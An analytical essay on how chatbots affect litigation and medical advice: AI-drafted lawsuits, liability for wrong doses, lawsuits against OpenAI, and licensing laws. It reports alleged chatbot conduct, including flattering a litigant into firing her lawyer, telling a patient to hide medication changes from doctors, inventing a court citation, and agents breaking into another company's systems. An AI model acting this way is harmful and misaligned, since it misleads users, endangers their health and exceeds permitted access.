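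Georgetown Law's other suggestion is more plausible. In 2025 the federal government dropped or weakened many consumer-protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, so people may have had to sue for themselves. Filings rose most that year, and civil rights is among the categories that grew most. But filings had already risen by 15 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, before these changes. The rise is also concentrated in fairly formulaic cases such as foreclosure and consumer credit, and hardly appears in patent or product liability suits, as one would expect if drafting had become easier.

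AI is probably the main cause of the rise in pro se filings. But as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, nobody has shown how many of these suits were filed only because of AI.

Results for people who represent themselves have hardly changed overall since ChatGPT's release. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards, while settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Georgetown Law takes the rise in settlements and the fall in losses as a hint that people are doing better, but a dismissal is also a defeat, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Outright wins stayed below 1 percent.

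Cohen-Sasson compared freely written complaints with and without signs of AI, all filed since ChatGPT came out:

| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row means very little because it covers only 47 flagged cases, three of which plaintiffs won. The other gaps are large enough to take seriously, but part of them may come from timing. The flagged complaints are mostly recent, since people used AI more each year. Recent cases have results only if they ended quickly, and quick results are often dismissals. So the flagged complaints would look somewhat worse even if AI had made no difference. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by giving every case the same 180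 days, but they couldn't separate cases with AI from cases without it.

If the rest of the gap is real, it may be because federal judges want facts that make a claim believable, which extra citations don't supply. Cohen-Sasson also thinks AI has removed two filters on weak cases. Writing a complaint used to be hard work, which discouraged people with weak cases from suing. Lawyers would also often warn them, but a chatbot tends to agree with them.

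### Who pays when drafting is free

The defendant is usually the first to pay for a hopeless lawsuit, because it still has to respond. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports that the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation after a woman used ChatGPT to produce 74 filings in a dispute she had already settled.

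The plaintiff can lose as well. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought a lawyer would have recovered something for her. He represented the defendant and benefits professionally when people hire lawyers, but he had no obvious reason to say that his own client might have had to pay.

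The added work for courts is easier to measure. Shah and Levy used 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log that record each motion, response, order or hearing. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than they had before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from the number of cases, which had nearly doubled. Entries per case also rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3.

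Lawyers contributed too. Entries in cases where both sides had lawyers rose 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. The number of entries is a crude measure of work, since a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 40-page motion. Judges also complain about the length of documents. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote in dismissing a self-represented suit that a litigant can't "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them.

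Fake citations add to a court's work because they take longer to check than real ones. A clerk can find a real case in a minute or so, but to be sure that a case doesn't exist, she has to rule out a misspelled name, a wrong volume number and a gap in the database. The court can make a lawyer pay for the wasted time, as the judge in Massachusetts did, but it is much less likely to recover money from someone who couldn't afford the filing fee.

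The remaining third parties, other people waiting for a judge, don't seem to be waiting longer so far. The share of cases that end within 180 days has stayed about the same, both for cases with lawyers and for cases without them. Judges and clerks must therefore be working harder, working more efficiently or giving each filing less attention, but the docket data can't show which. Only Congress can add federal judges. Shah and Levy say interim guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, though Saxena reports that over 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once.

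The third prediction therefore holds for the volume of paperwork and probably for opponents' legal bills, but nobody has totaled either. Georgetown Law fairly complains that accounts of this problem focus on self-represented litigants, when companies can now file cheaply too. A few companies bring most of the debt-collection suits in state courts, and many of them hope to win by default when the debtor doesn't respond. If AI lets those companies file even more suits, the burden falls on courts and on defendants poorer than the plaintiff.

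### Valid claims or weak ones

More lawsuits may also mean that courts hear more good claims. Nan Zhong wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and a court has since let part of one suit go ahead despite an attempt to have it thrown out. Zhong manages software engineers at Google, so he is not a typical litigant, but the difficulty he describes in finding a lawyer is common.

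The totals give this argument some support. Before ChatGPT, about 390 self-represented cases per quarter settled within 180 days, and by 2025 more than 900 did. As Cohen-Sasson notes, if the success rate stays the same while the number of suits doubles, twice as many people succeed. But a defendant may settle a good claim to avoid losing in court, or a bad one because settling is cheaper than paying lawyers to read more filings. The court data don't record settlement amounts.

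Settlement amounts would help separate the two. If the new suits are as good as the old ones, the typical payment should stay about the same. If defendants are mostly paying to make the suits go away, it should shrink towards the cost of a few weeks of a lawyer's time. Researchers could also take a random sample of complaints from before and after 2022, rewrite them in the same plain style to hide any use of AI, and ask lawyers which ones describe a real legal wrong. A survey could ask new plaintiffs what they would have done without a chatbot, though people are not very good at answering such questions.

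A randomised trial would be better still. Courts already run self-help centres, and some could offer an AI tool to a random half of visitors. Researchers would follow everyone, including people who decided not to sue, since talking someone out of a hopeless case is a success that never appears in court records. State courts would be the best place for the trial because they handle over 90 percent of civil cases. In debt cases, the main outcome to measure would be the number of default judgments. If a chatbot helps defendants turn up and dispute debts they don't owe, the court gets more paperwork but is more likely to reach the right result.

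## Who is liable when published or generated advice is wrong

A judge can fine a lawyer for citing invented cases because she signed the filing, but nobody signs the advice a chatbot gives a patient at home. The fourth of the six predictions was that nobody will take responsibility for such advice unless the law makes someone responsible. Whether the law does so depends on who gave the advice, and courts are still deciding whether anyone is liable for a chatbot's advice.

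### One wrong dose from four sources

People who take the drug methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis normally take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If a man is injured because he was told to take it daily, his chances of compensation in the United States depend heavily on whether the advice came from a newspaper's health column, a stranger's forum post, a chatbot or his own doctor.

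| Source of the dose | Whom he could sue | Ground | What he must prove | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper column | Publisher or columnist | Negligence | A duty to readers, carelessness, and that it caused the injury | Courts rarely find that publishers owe readers such a duty |
| Forum post | The poster | Negligence | The same, and who the poster is | Strangers seldom owe a duty, and federal law protects the site |
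| Chatbot | The company behind it | Negligence or product liability | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the injury | Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product |
| Doctor | The doctor, often also the employer | Malpractice | Care below a competent colleague's standard, and that it caused the injury | He usually has to pay another doctor to testify |

Publishers mostly get sued for defamation, which protects the people a story is about. The plaintiff must show that the paper published a false statement of fact about him, that it was at fault, and that the statement damaged his reputation. A reader who takes the wrong dose on a newspaper's advice has no defamation claim, because the error didn't damage his reputation.

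In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts, and that the ideas in a book weren't a product. The European Union's top court reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A woman who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

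So newspapers were legally accountable to the people they wrote about, but hardly at all to readers who acted on what they printed. A reader who replaces a health column with a chatbot therefore loses very little legal protection, unlike a patient who replaces a doctor with one. A doctor usually carries insurance, and if she wrote "daily" on the prescription, almost any rheumatologist could testify that she was careless.

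Clients of lawyers formally have similar rights, but those rights are harder to use. A tenant whose lawyer missed a deadline must prove both that the lawyer was careless and that she would have won her original case, so the court has to try that case as part of the new one.

### How Section 230 separated platforms from publishers

A newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's defamatory letter, but if the reader posts the same letter on Facebook, only the reader is liable. The difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In 1995, a New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy was a publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. An earlier ruling had held that a service that didn't moderate posts was not liable for them. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate, which Congress wanted to remove.

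Under the key sentence of Section 230, no online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied (Brown, *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*). AOL used this protection in 1997 to defeat a claim over defamatory posts, and Facebook used it in 2020 to defeat a lawsuit related to terrorism (Fortune, 2025). AOL was protected even though the man who sued had told the company about the posts.

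Supporters of platforms' immunity from liability for users' posts argue that a site with millions of posts can't check each one. If it were liable for them, it would delete anything that anyone complained about, including true accusations against powerful people. A small forum for patients with a rare disease would probably close. Critics reply that the immunity also covers companies that recommend harmful posts and earn money from them, and that it leaves the victim with only an anonymous stranger to sue. Both arguments seem right. The immunity let platforms replace newspaper editors without taking on a newspaper's liability for what it publishes.

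Courts have recently allowed some claims about how platforms work, rather than what users post. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) describes an April ruling in which Massachusetts's highest court let a suit over Instagram's allegedly addictive features continue. But Section 230 still gives platforms strong protection from liability for other people's content. A federal judge in California relied on it in September 2026 to dismiss, for now, a suit against Google over scam apps in its store (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

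### Text that a company's own model writes

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A chatbot company seems to fit that description, since its model generated the words. According to Brown, Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, agrees that it doesn't protect a chatbot's own output.

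AI companies could answer that a model only remixes what other people have written. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this defense should fail if the false statement didn't exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange words they have heard and can still commit libel. These arguments are weaker when a chatbot repeats a dosing error it found on a website. If the chatbot quotes the page and links to it, the company's position is closer to that of a search engine.

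Jess Miers, then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a different case for protection. GZERO Media quotes her argument that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", so users should bear the liability. This makes sense for someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a libel, but it is unconvincing for the man with arthritis, whose question didn't include the word "daily". Many real conversations fall in between. A man might say that his friend takes methotrexate every day and ask whether that's all right, and the chatbot might agree. Reason cites the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts could treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", for which there is no clear precedent.

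The rulings so far mostly concern other uses of AI. In 2024, a court decided that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but two other decisions found that Meta might lose its protection when its AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In the more recent Meta case, *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge accepted that such text might be Meta's own creation (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026). Both Meta decisions were early rulings that let claims continue, so they didn't establish that Meta was liable.

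The best-known early ruling on a chatbot's conversations came in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. The judge let most of the family's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer to a user, but it probably doesn't, given the statute's wording.

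### What patients allege against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that represents him, contains his allegations, which no court has tested. He had been ill since 2022 and says doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he began asking ChatGPT about them. The GPT-4o model allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan.

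Winters alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner and told him his dizzy spells wouldn't count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. When he later mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly answered that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, clots in both lungs nearly killed him. He says his doctors thought immobility had probably caused them.

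Winters will have to prove that the advice caused his injury, and his lawyers give two accounts of how it did. Either lying still produced the clots, or ChatGPT explained away the symptoms of clots he already had and delayed his treatment. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. His lawyers quote an exchange about the recliner that took place only a couple of weeks before he collapsed, so that advice probably came too late to cause the first clots. The second account therefore looks stronger. OpenAI can reply that his family was urging him to see a doctor and that nothing prevented him from going.

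The complaint also seems hastily written. It seeks damages under California provisions that cover the claims of people who have died, though Winters is alive. His lawyers may have adapted it from one of their wrongful-death suits, and they can probably correct the mistake.

David Rosenthal, a Washington man, is suing under California law, alleging that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting the chatbot.

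The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking her anti-seizure drug (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their complaint describes a cut from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to zero (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*, 2026). Causation may be hard to prove here too, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medication.

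The case closest to a plain wrong dose is that of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that he followed ChatGPT's advice about drugs. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

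OpenAI's public answer to Winters was that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). In court, it may defend itself as it has in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be weaker in a medical case, because Winters's lawyers can quote OpenAI's own figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health, which make it hard to claim that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen patients acting on the answers.

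None of these suits seems to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026. In February a California court grouped 12 cases against OpenAI, mostly about psychological harm, in San Francisco (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Winters's suit has since joined them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

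### Careless companies and defective products

Winters makes eight claims, including one for unlicensed practice of medicine and one against Altman personally for allegedly rushing safety checks. Most of the others rely on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, he must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. His lawyers' best argument is probably that OpenAI could already end conversations automatically, and allegedly did so for copyright requests but not for medical emergencies. If that is true, the company can't easily argue that such a safeguard was impossible.

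Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect injured him. He doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. California courts may find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. OpenAI could then present evidence about the people its health advice has helped.

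The court must first accept that ChatGPT is a product. The judges in the mushroom case refused to treat a book's ideas as a product. They distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose resembles both the mushroom encyclopedia and the faulty software.

This helps explain why Winters's lawyers focus on flattery, memory and human-sounding phrases more than on particular wrong answers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a general shift towards claims that don't treat an online service as a publisher. The approach is sensible, but it may make a chatbot that flatters a sick man for months easier to sue over than one that tells him in a single polite sentence to take methotrexate daily, even though the wrong dose is the plainer mistake.

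State legislators could settle whether chatbots are products. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly allow product liability claims against chatbot providers. A committee approved it on 19 October 2026 and sent it to another committee, so it isn't law. Its supporters say it follows a model bill that the privacy group EPIC helped write, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

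The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If a defect or causal link seems likely but the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove it, the court can presume it. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

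The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, consistent with the horseradish ruling. An AI company could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient would answer that the software malfunctioned in producing it. The patient's argument seems better, because the AI system generates the mistake itself whereas a newspaper only prints a columnist's, but European courts will have to decide.

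This offers little help to people who get bad legal advice, because product liability in Europe and America covers injuries and damaged property but generally not purely financial losses. A worker who drops a good claim because of a chatbot would have to rely on another ground, such as negligent misrepresentation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal accepted that ground against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The correct answer was also on the website. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the passenger won a few hundred dollars.

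### What a disclaimer can do

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that OpenAI's warnings meant no reasonable reader could take the output as fact, and that the company's efforts to reduce false statements showed it hadn't been negligent.

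The ruling is less useful to OpenAI in medical cases. The journalist soon found out that the accusation was false, so Walters's reputation hardly suffered, but a patient may act on an answer without checking it. A company that sells a health service would also find it awkward to argue that no reasonable person would believe its answers.

A label under ChatGPT's text box warned that it can make mistakes. Winters's lawyers call the label "small" and "meager", and allege that ChatGPT reminded him to see a doctor less often the longer he talked to it. In October 2024 it told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. By February 2025 it was interpreting his test results and offering a treatment plan. A fixed, general label is probably weak protection when the answer above it tells someone to stay at home.

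AI companies also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms have in recent years capped it at $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. American courts often refuse to enforce such limits against injured people. California's supreme court held in 1963 that a hospital couldn't make patients sign away their right to sue for negligence, and manufacturers generally can't use a contract to avoid liability when a defective product hurts someone. So whether a chatbot counts as a product also affects how likely courts are to enforce these limits.

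The fourth prediction has held up fairly well so far. AI companies have improved their health answers, but no large one seems to have offered to compensate patients who follow a wrong answer. They have accepted responsibility when it suited them, as in 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. Copyright holders were already suing, and those customers had lawyers who would have asked about the risk before signing. Patients with free accounts don't have that bargaining power.

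### Who else can read the chat

Chatbot users aren't protected by the duty of confidentiality that doctors and lawyers have, so they rely mainly on a privacy policy that the company can change. America's main health-privacy law covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a chatbot company to which a patient uploads his own records, as Winters did with X-rays and laboratory results.

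People who discuss their legal case with a chatbot also risk having those chats used against them. Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the material because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to disclose chats to the authorities, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if they had.

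People without lawyers may be better off. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, because court rules protect what a litigant prepares for her own case. That protection covers only preparation for litigation, so it probably doesn't extend to someone who, before any dispute exists, asks a chatbot whether she has broken the law.

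A written record can also help the user. Patients and doctors often remember a consultation differently, but Winters can show a court the messages.

When a chatbot company fails, its records of users' chats can be put up for sale. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy in October and that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid over $32 million and would receive user data, except data from people under 18. The sale still needed a court's approval. A doctor who buys a practice takes over the duty to keep its patients' records confidential, but the buyer of a chatbot's logs takes on no comparable professional duty.

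The bankruptcy also weakens the argument that having an identifiable company behind each chatbot makes chatbots more accountable than anonymous posters. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January, according to ArentFox Schiff. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI now has to compete with its other creditors.

### What strict liability could take away

Winters wants the court to make OpenAI refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment. That might have saved him from a bad answer, but it would also deny answers to people who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor. Strict liability could lead OpenAI to refuse these questions even without a court order.

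Suppose a million people with no doctor ask a chatbot about a drug. Without an answer, 500 of them would be seriously harmed. If the chatbot answers, some answers will be wrong and 100 people will be seriously harmed. That is 400 fewer injuries, but nobody pays the company for preventing them. If the company must pay $1 million for each of the 100, its answers cost $100 each, so it will stop giving them away and 400 more people will be hurt. A doctor faces the same risk but can include the cost of insurance in her fee.

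A negligence rule would lower this cost, since the company would pay only for mistakes that reasonable care would have prevented. If that covered 10 of the 100 mistakes, the cost would fall to $10 an answer, which is still a lot for a free service. Supporters of strict liability can reply that companies would respond partly by making fewer mistakes, and that a company with no liability has too little reason to do so, as happened with platforms under Section 230.

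The objection has a precedent in vaccines. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers left the market, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress responded with a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI advice could keep free answers available and still compensate the people they harm. Its administrators would have to determine whether the advice or the illness caused the harm, and establishing causation has been difficult even with vaccines.

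## Who is allowed to give legal and medical advice

Compensation helps people after bad advice has hurt them, while licensing laws are meant to keep bad advisers away from them. Journalists had no licensing laws to protect them when the web arrived. Lawyers and doctors have them, so the fifth prediction was that people would bypass these professionals more slowly where a step needs permission.

Chatbots now advise millions of people despite laws against unlicensed advice, but they have made much less progress with steps that need a professional's signature, such as prescriptions.

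### From open practice to corporate bans

American lawyers did not always have this protection. Kalish recounts that many states let almost anyone represent a client from the Revolution until the mid-1800s. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Many states also repealed their medical licensing laws or stopped enforcing them before the Civil War, then brought them back later in the century.

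Illinois was stricter with lawyers. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused to accept a document because an unlicensed agent had signed it for the plaintiff. The court said the law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", but in this case the plaintiff lost his filing.

States began applying laws against unauthorised practice (providing legal or medical services without the required licence) to companies when companies started doing legal work in bulk. Banks drew up wills, title companies prepared deeds and collection agencies pursued debts, often for less than a lawyer would charge. New York banned corporations from practising law in 1909, and Illinois followed in 1917.

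Supporters of these bans say they protect clients, because a bank that drafts a customer's will has a reason to name itself as executor and owes its loyalty to shareholders. Critics say lawyers wanted to get rid of competitors, and they point out that the bans came when companies, and not just incompetent individuals, began to take lawyers' business. Both accounts fit the history, but if the rules mainly protect clients, most complaints should come from clients. No client has complained in the two disputes that matter most for chatbots, though two cases are too few to generalize from.

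The closest precedents concern a book and a computer program. Norman Dacey, who wasn't a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in the 1960s, with forms for readers to fill in. A lawyers' association sued, but New York's highest court decided in 1967 that he hadn't practised law, because a book sold to the public isn't advice to anyone in particular. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and chose documents for them, had practised law. The Texas legislature promptly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer.

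Legal advice from a chatbot looks like unauthorised practice by the reasoning in Dacey's case, because the chatbot answers one person about her own problem. A prominent disclaimer might be enough to make it legal under the Texas exemption, but most states have no such exemption.

### An insurer sues OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose employees had disability insurance with a separate company, Nippon Life. According to the complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), she claimed disability benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal that barred her from suing over them again.

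A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and explained that she couldn't reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that he had dismissed her perspective and tried to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, based on the claim that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page.

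The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started another suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. The complaint lists 87 motions, notices, requests and similar documents that she filed after the motion to reopen. The usual figure of 74 leaves out most of her requests that the judge treat some fact as beyond dispute. One document cited a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, that does not exist, although a real Illinois case has the same name. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it gave the same false citation and a summary.

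These are one side's allegations. One of the lawyers listed on the complaint is an in-house lawyer whom Dela Torre had accused of forgery, so its account of her motives is not impartial. But the court's refusal is on record, and her own lawyer had correctly advised her that the case was closed, advice that a single ChatGPT answer allegedly turned her against.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her abuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. It bases the last claim on the state's old Attorney Act, which begins "No person shall be permitted to practice". Kalish points out that the 1917 ban on corporate practice fits a company much better, but Nippon didn't use it.

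OpenAI's lawyers argued in May 2026 that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. This argument is weak by itself because the defendant is OpenAI, and courts often treat companies as persons. A better argument would be that Illinois wouldn't have needed a separate law for corporations if its older law already covered them.

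OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a research tool that "advances access to justice", and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use it. She was, but the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't extend to their helpers. Kalish thinks a friend who gave her the same help would clearly have broken the law.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while calling it a machine that predicts words. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, since a law library also has no legal skill and still helps people who can't afford a lawyer. But ChatGPT, unlike a library, can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

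To win its claim about the settlement, Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew of the agreement and intended her to break it. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer quoted by The Indiana Lawyer, doubts that an inanimate object can intend anything. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tool and that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model. It also argues that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon quotes OpenAI, which described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough, because intent depends on whether the AI desired the outcome.

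Nippon's theory of OpenAI's intent seems strained, because designing a chatbot to keep people talking is very different from wanting one woman in Illinois to break a contract. The licensing claim is stronger on the facts. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, applies a Minnesota test of whether someone sought and received legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it, and concludes that a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have been practising law.

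Nippon is an odd plaintiff for that claim, though, because it objects to what it cost to deal with the free advice Dela Torre got from ChatGPT. It is not a client who got bad advice or a lawyer who lost business. Dela Torre, whom the statute exists to protect, regards ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. Judges can limit Nippon's costs by restricting what a litigant may file, without deciding what a chatbot may say to everyone else in the state. OpenAI's request to dismiss the case was still pending in October 2026.

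### Advice as speech

Anyone who wants to stop chatbots from giving advice also has to deal with the First Amendment, because advice consists of words. The clearest test involves human advisers whom Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train. These volunteers, including a pastor, John Udo-Okon, aren't lawyers. They would give free advice to New Yorkers being sued by debt collectors and help them fill in a simple form. New York treats this as the unauthorised practice of law.

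A district judge first sided with Upsolve, reasoning that the state was regulating speech based on its content. Such laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. In September 2025, a federal appeals court set aside the judge's ruling in an opinion by Judge Sullivan (2025) and told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet. The state then won in March 2026, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

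The case has returned to the appeals court, and the sides now disagree about whether New York needs evidence that the advice harms people. Shapiro, in *Upsolve v. James*, objects that the lower court ruled for the state with no evidence either way on record. The objection is reasonable, because although New York shouldn't have to wait until a volunteer's advice seriously harms someone, it could at least compare debtors who had such help with the many who never answer the lawsuit and lose by default.

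About three weeks after New York's win, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) strengthened the objection. Colorado had banned therapists from trying to change a young patient's sexual orientation, and a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy sued. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the court held, by eight to one, that strict scrutiny applied, and rejected the state's argument that it was merely regulating professional conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* criticizes the decision, saying it "dramatically shrinks" the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners say.

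Licensing laws are still easier to defend than Colorado's law was, because Colorado favoured one viewpoint by allowing a counsellor to support a patient's sexual orientation but not to try to change it. New York's licensing law, by contrast, forbids an untrained volunteer to advise a debtor, whatever the advice is. But every state that licenses advisers would like to argue that it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, and the Supreme Court has now rejected that argument for talk therapy.

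These protections may not extend to chatbots. The judge in the Character.AI case rejected the company's free-speech defence, though only at an early stage. Users may have a better claim than companies. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia ban on advertising drug prices, partly because customers had an interest in hearing them. By that reasoning, a law that stopped chatbots from answering medical questions at all would be hard to defend. But a law that stopped them from claiming to be doctors would probably survive, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims.

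### Bans and false titles

By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had nevertheless banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Illinois's 2025 law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork but not to treat patients, and violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

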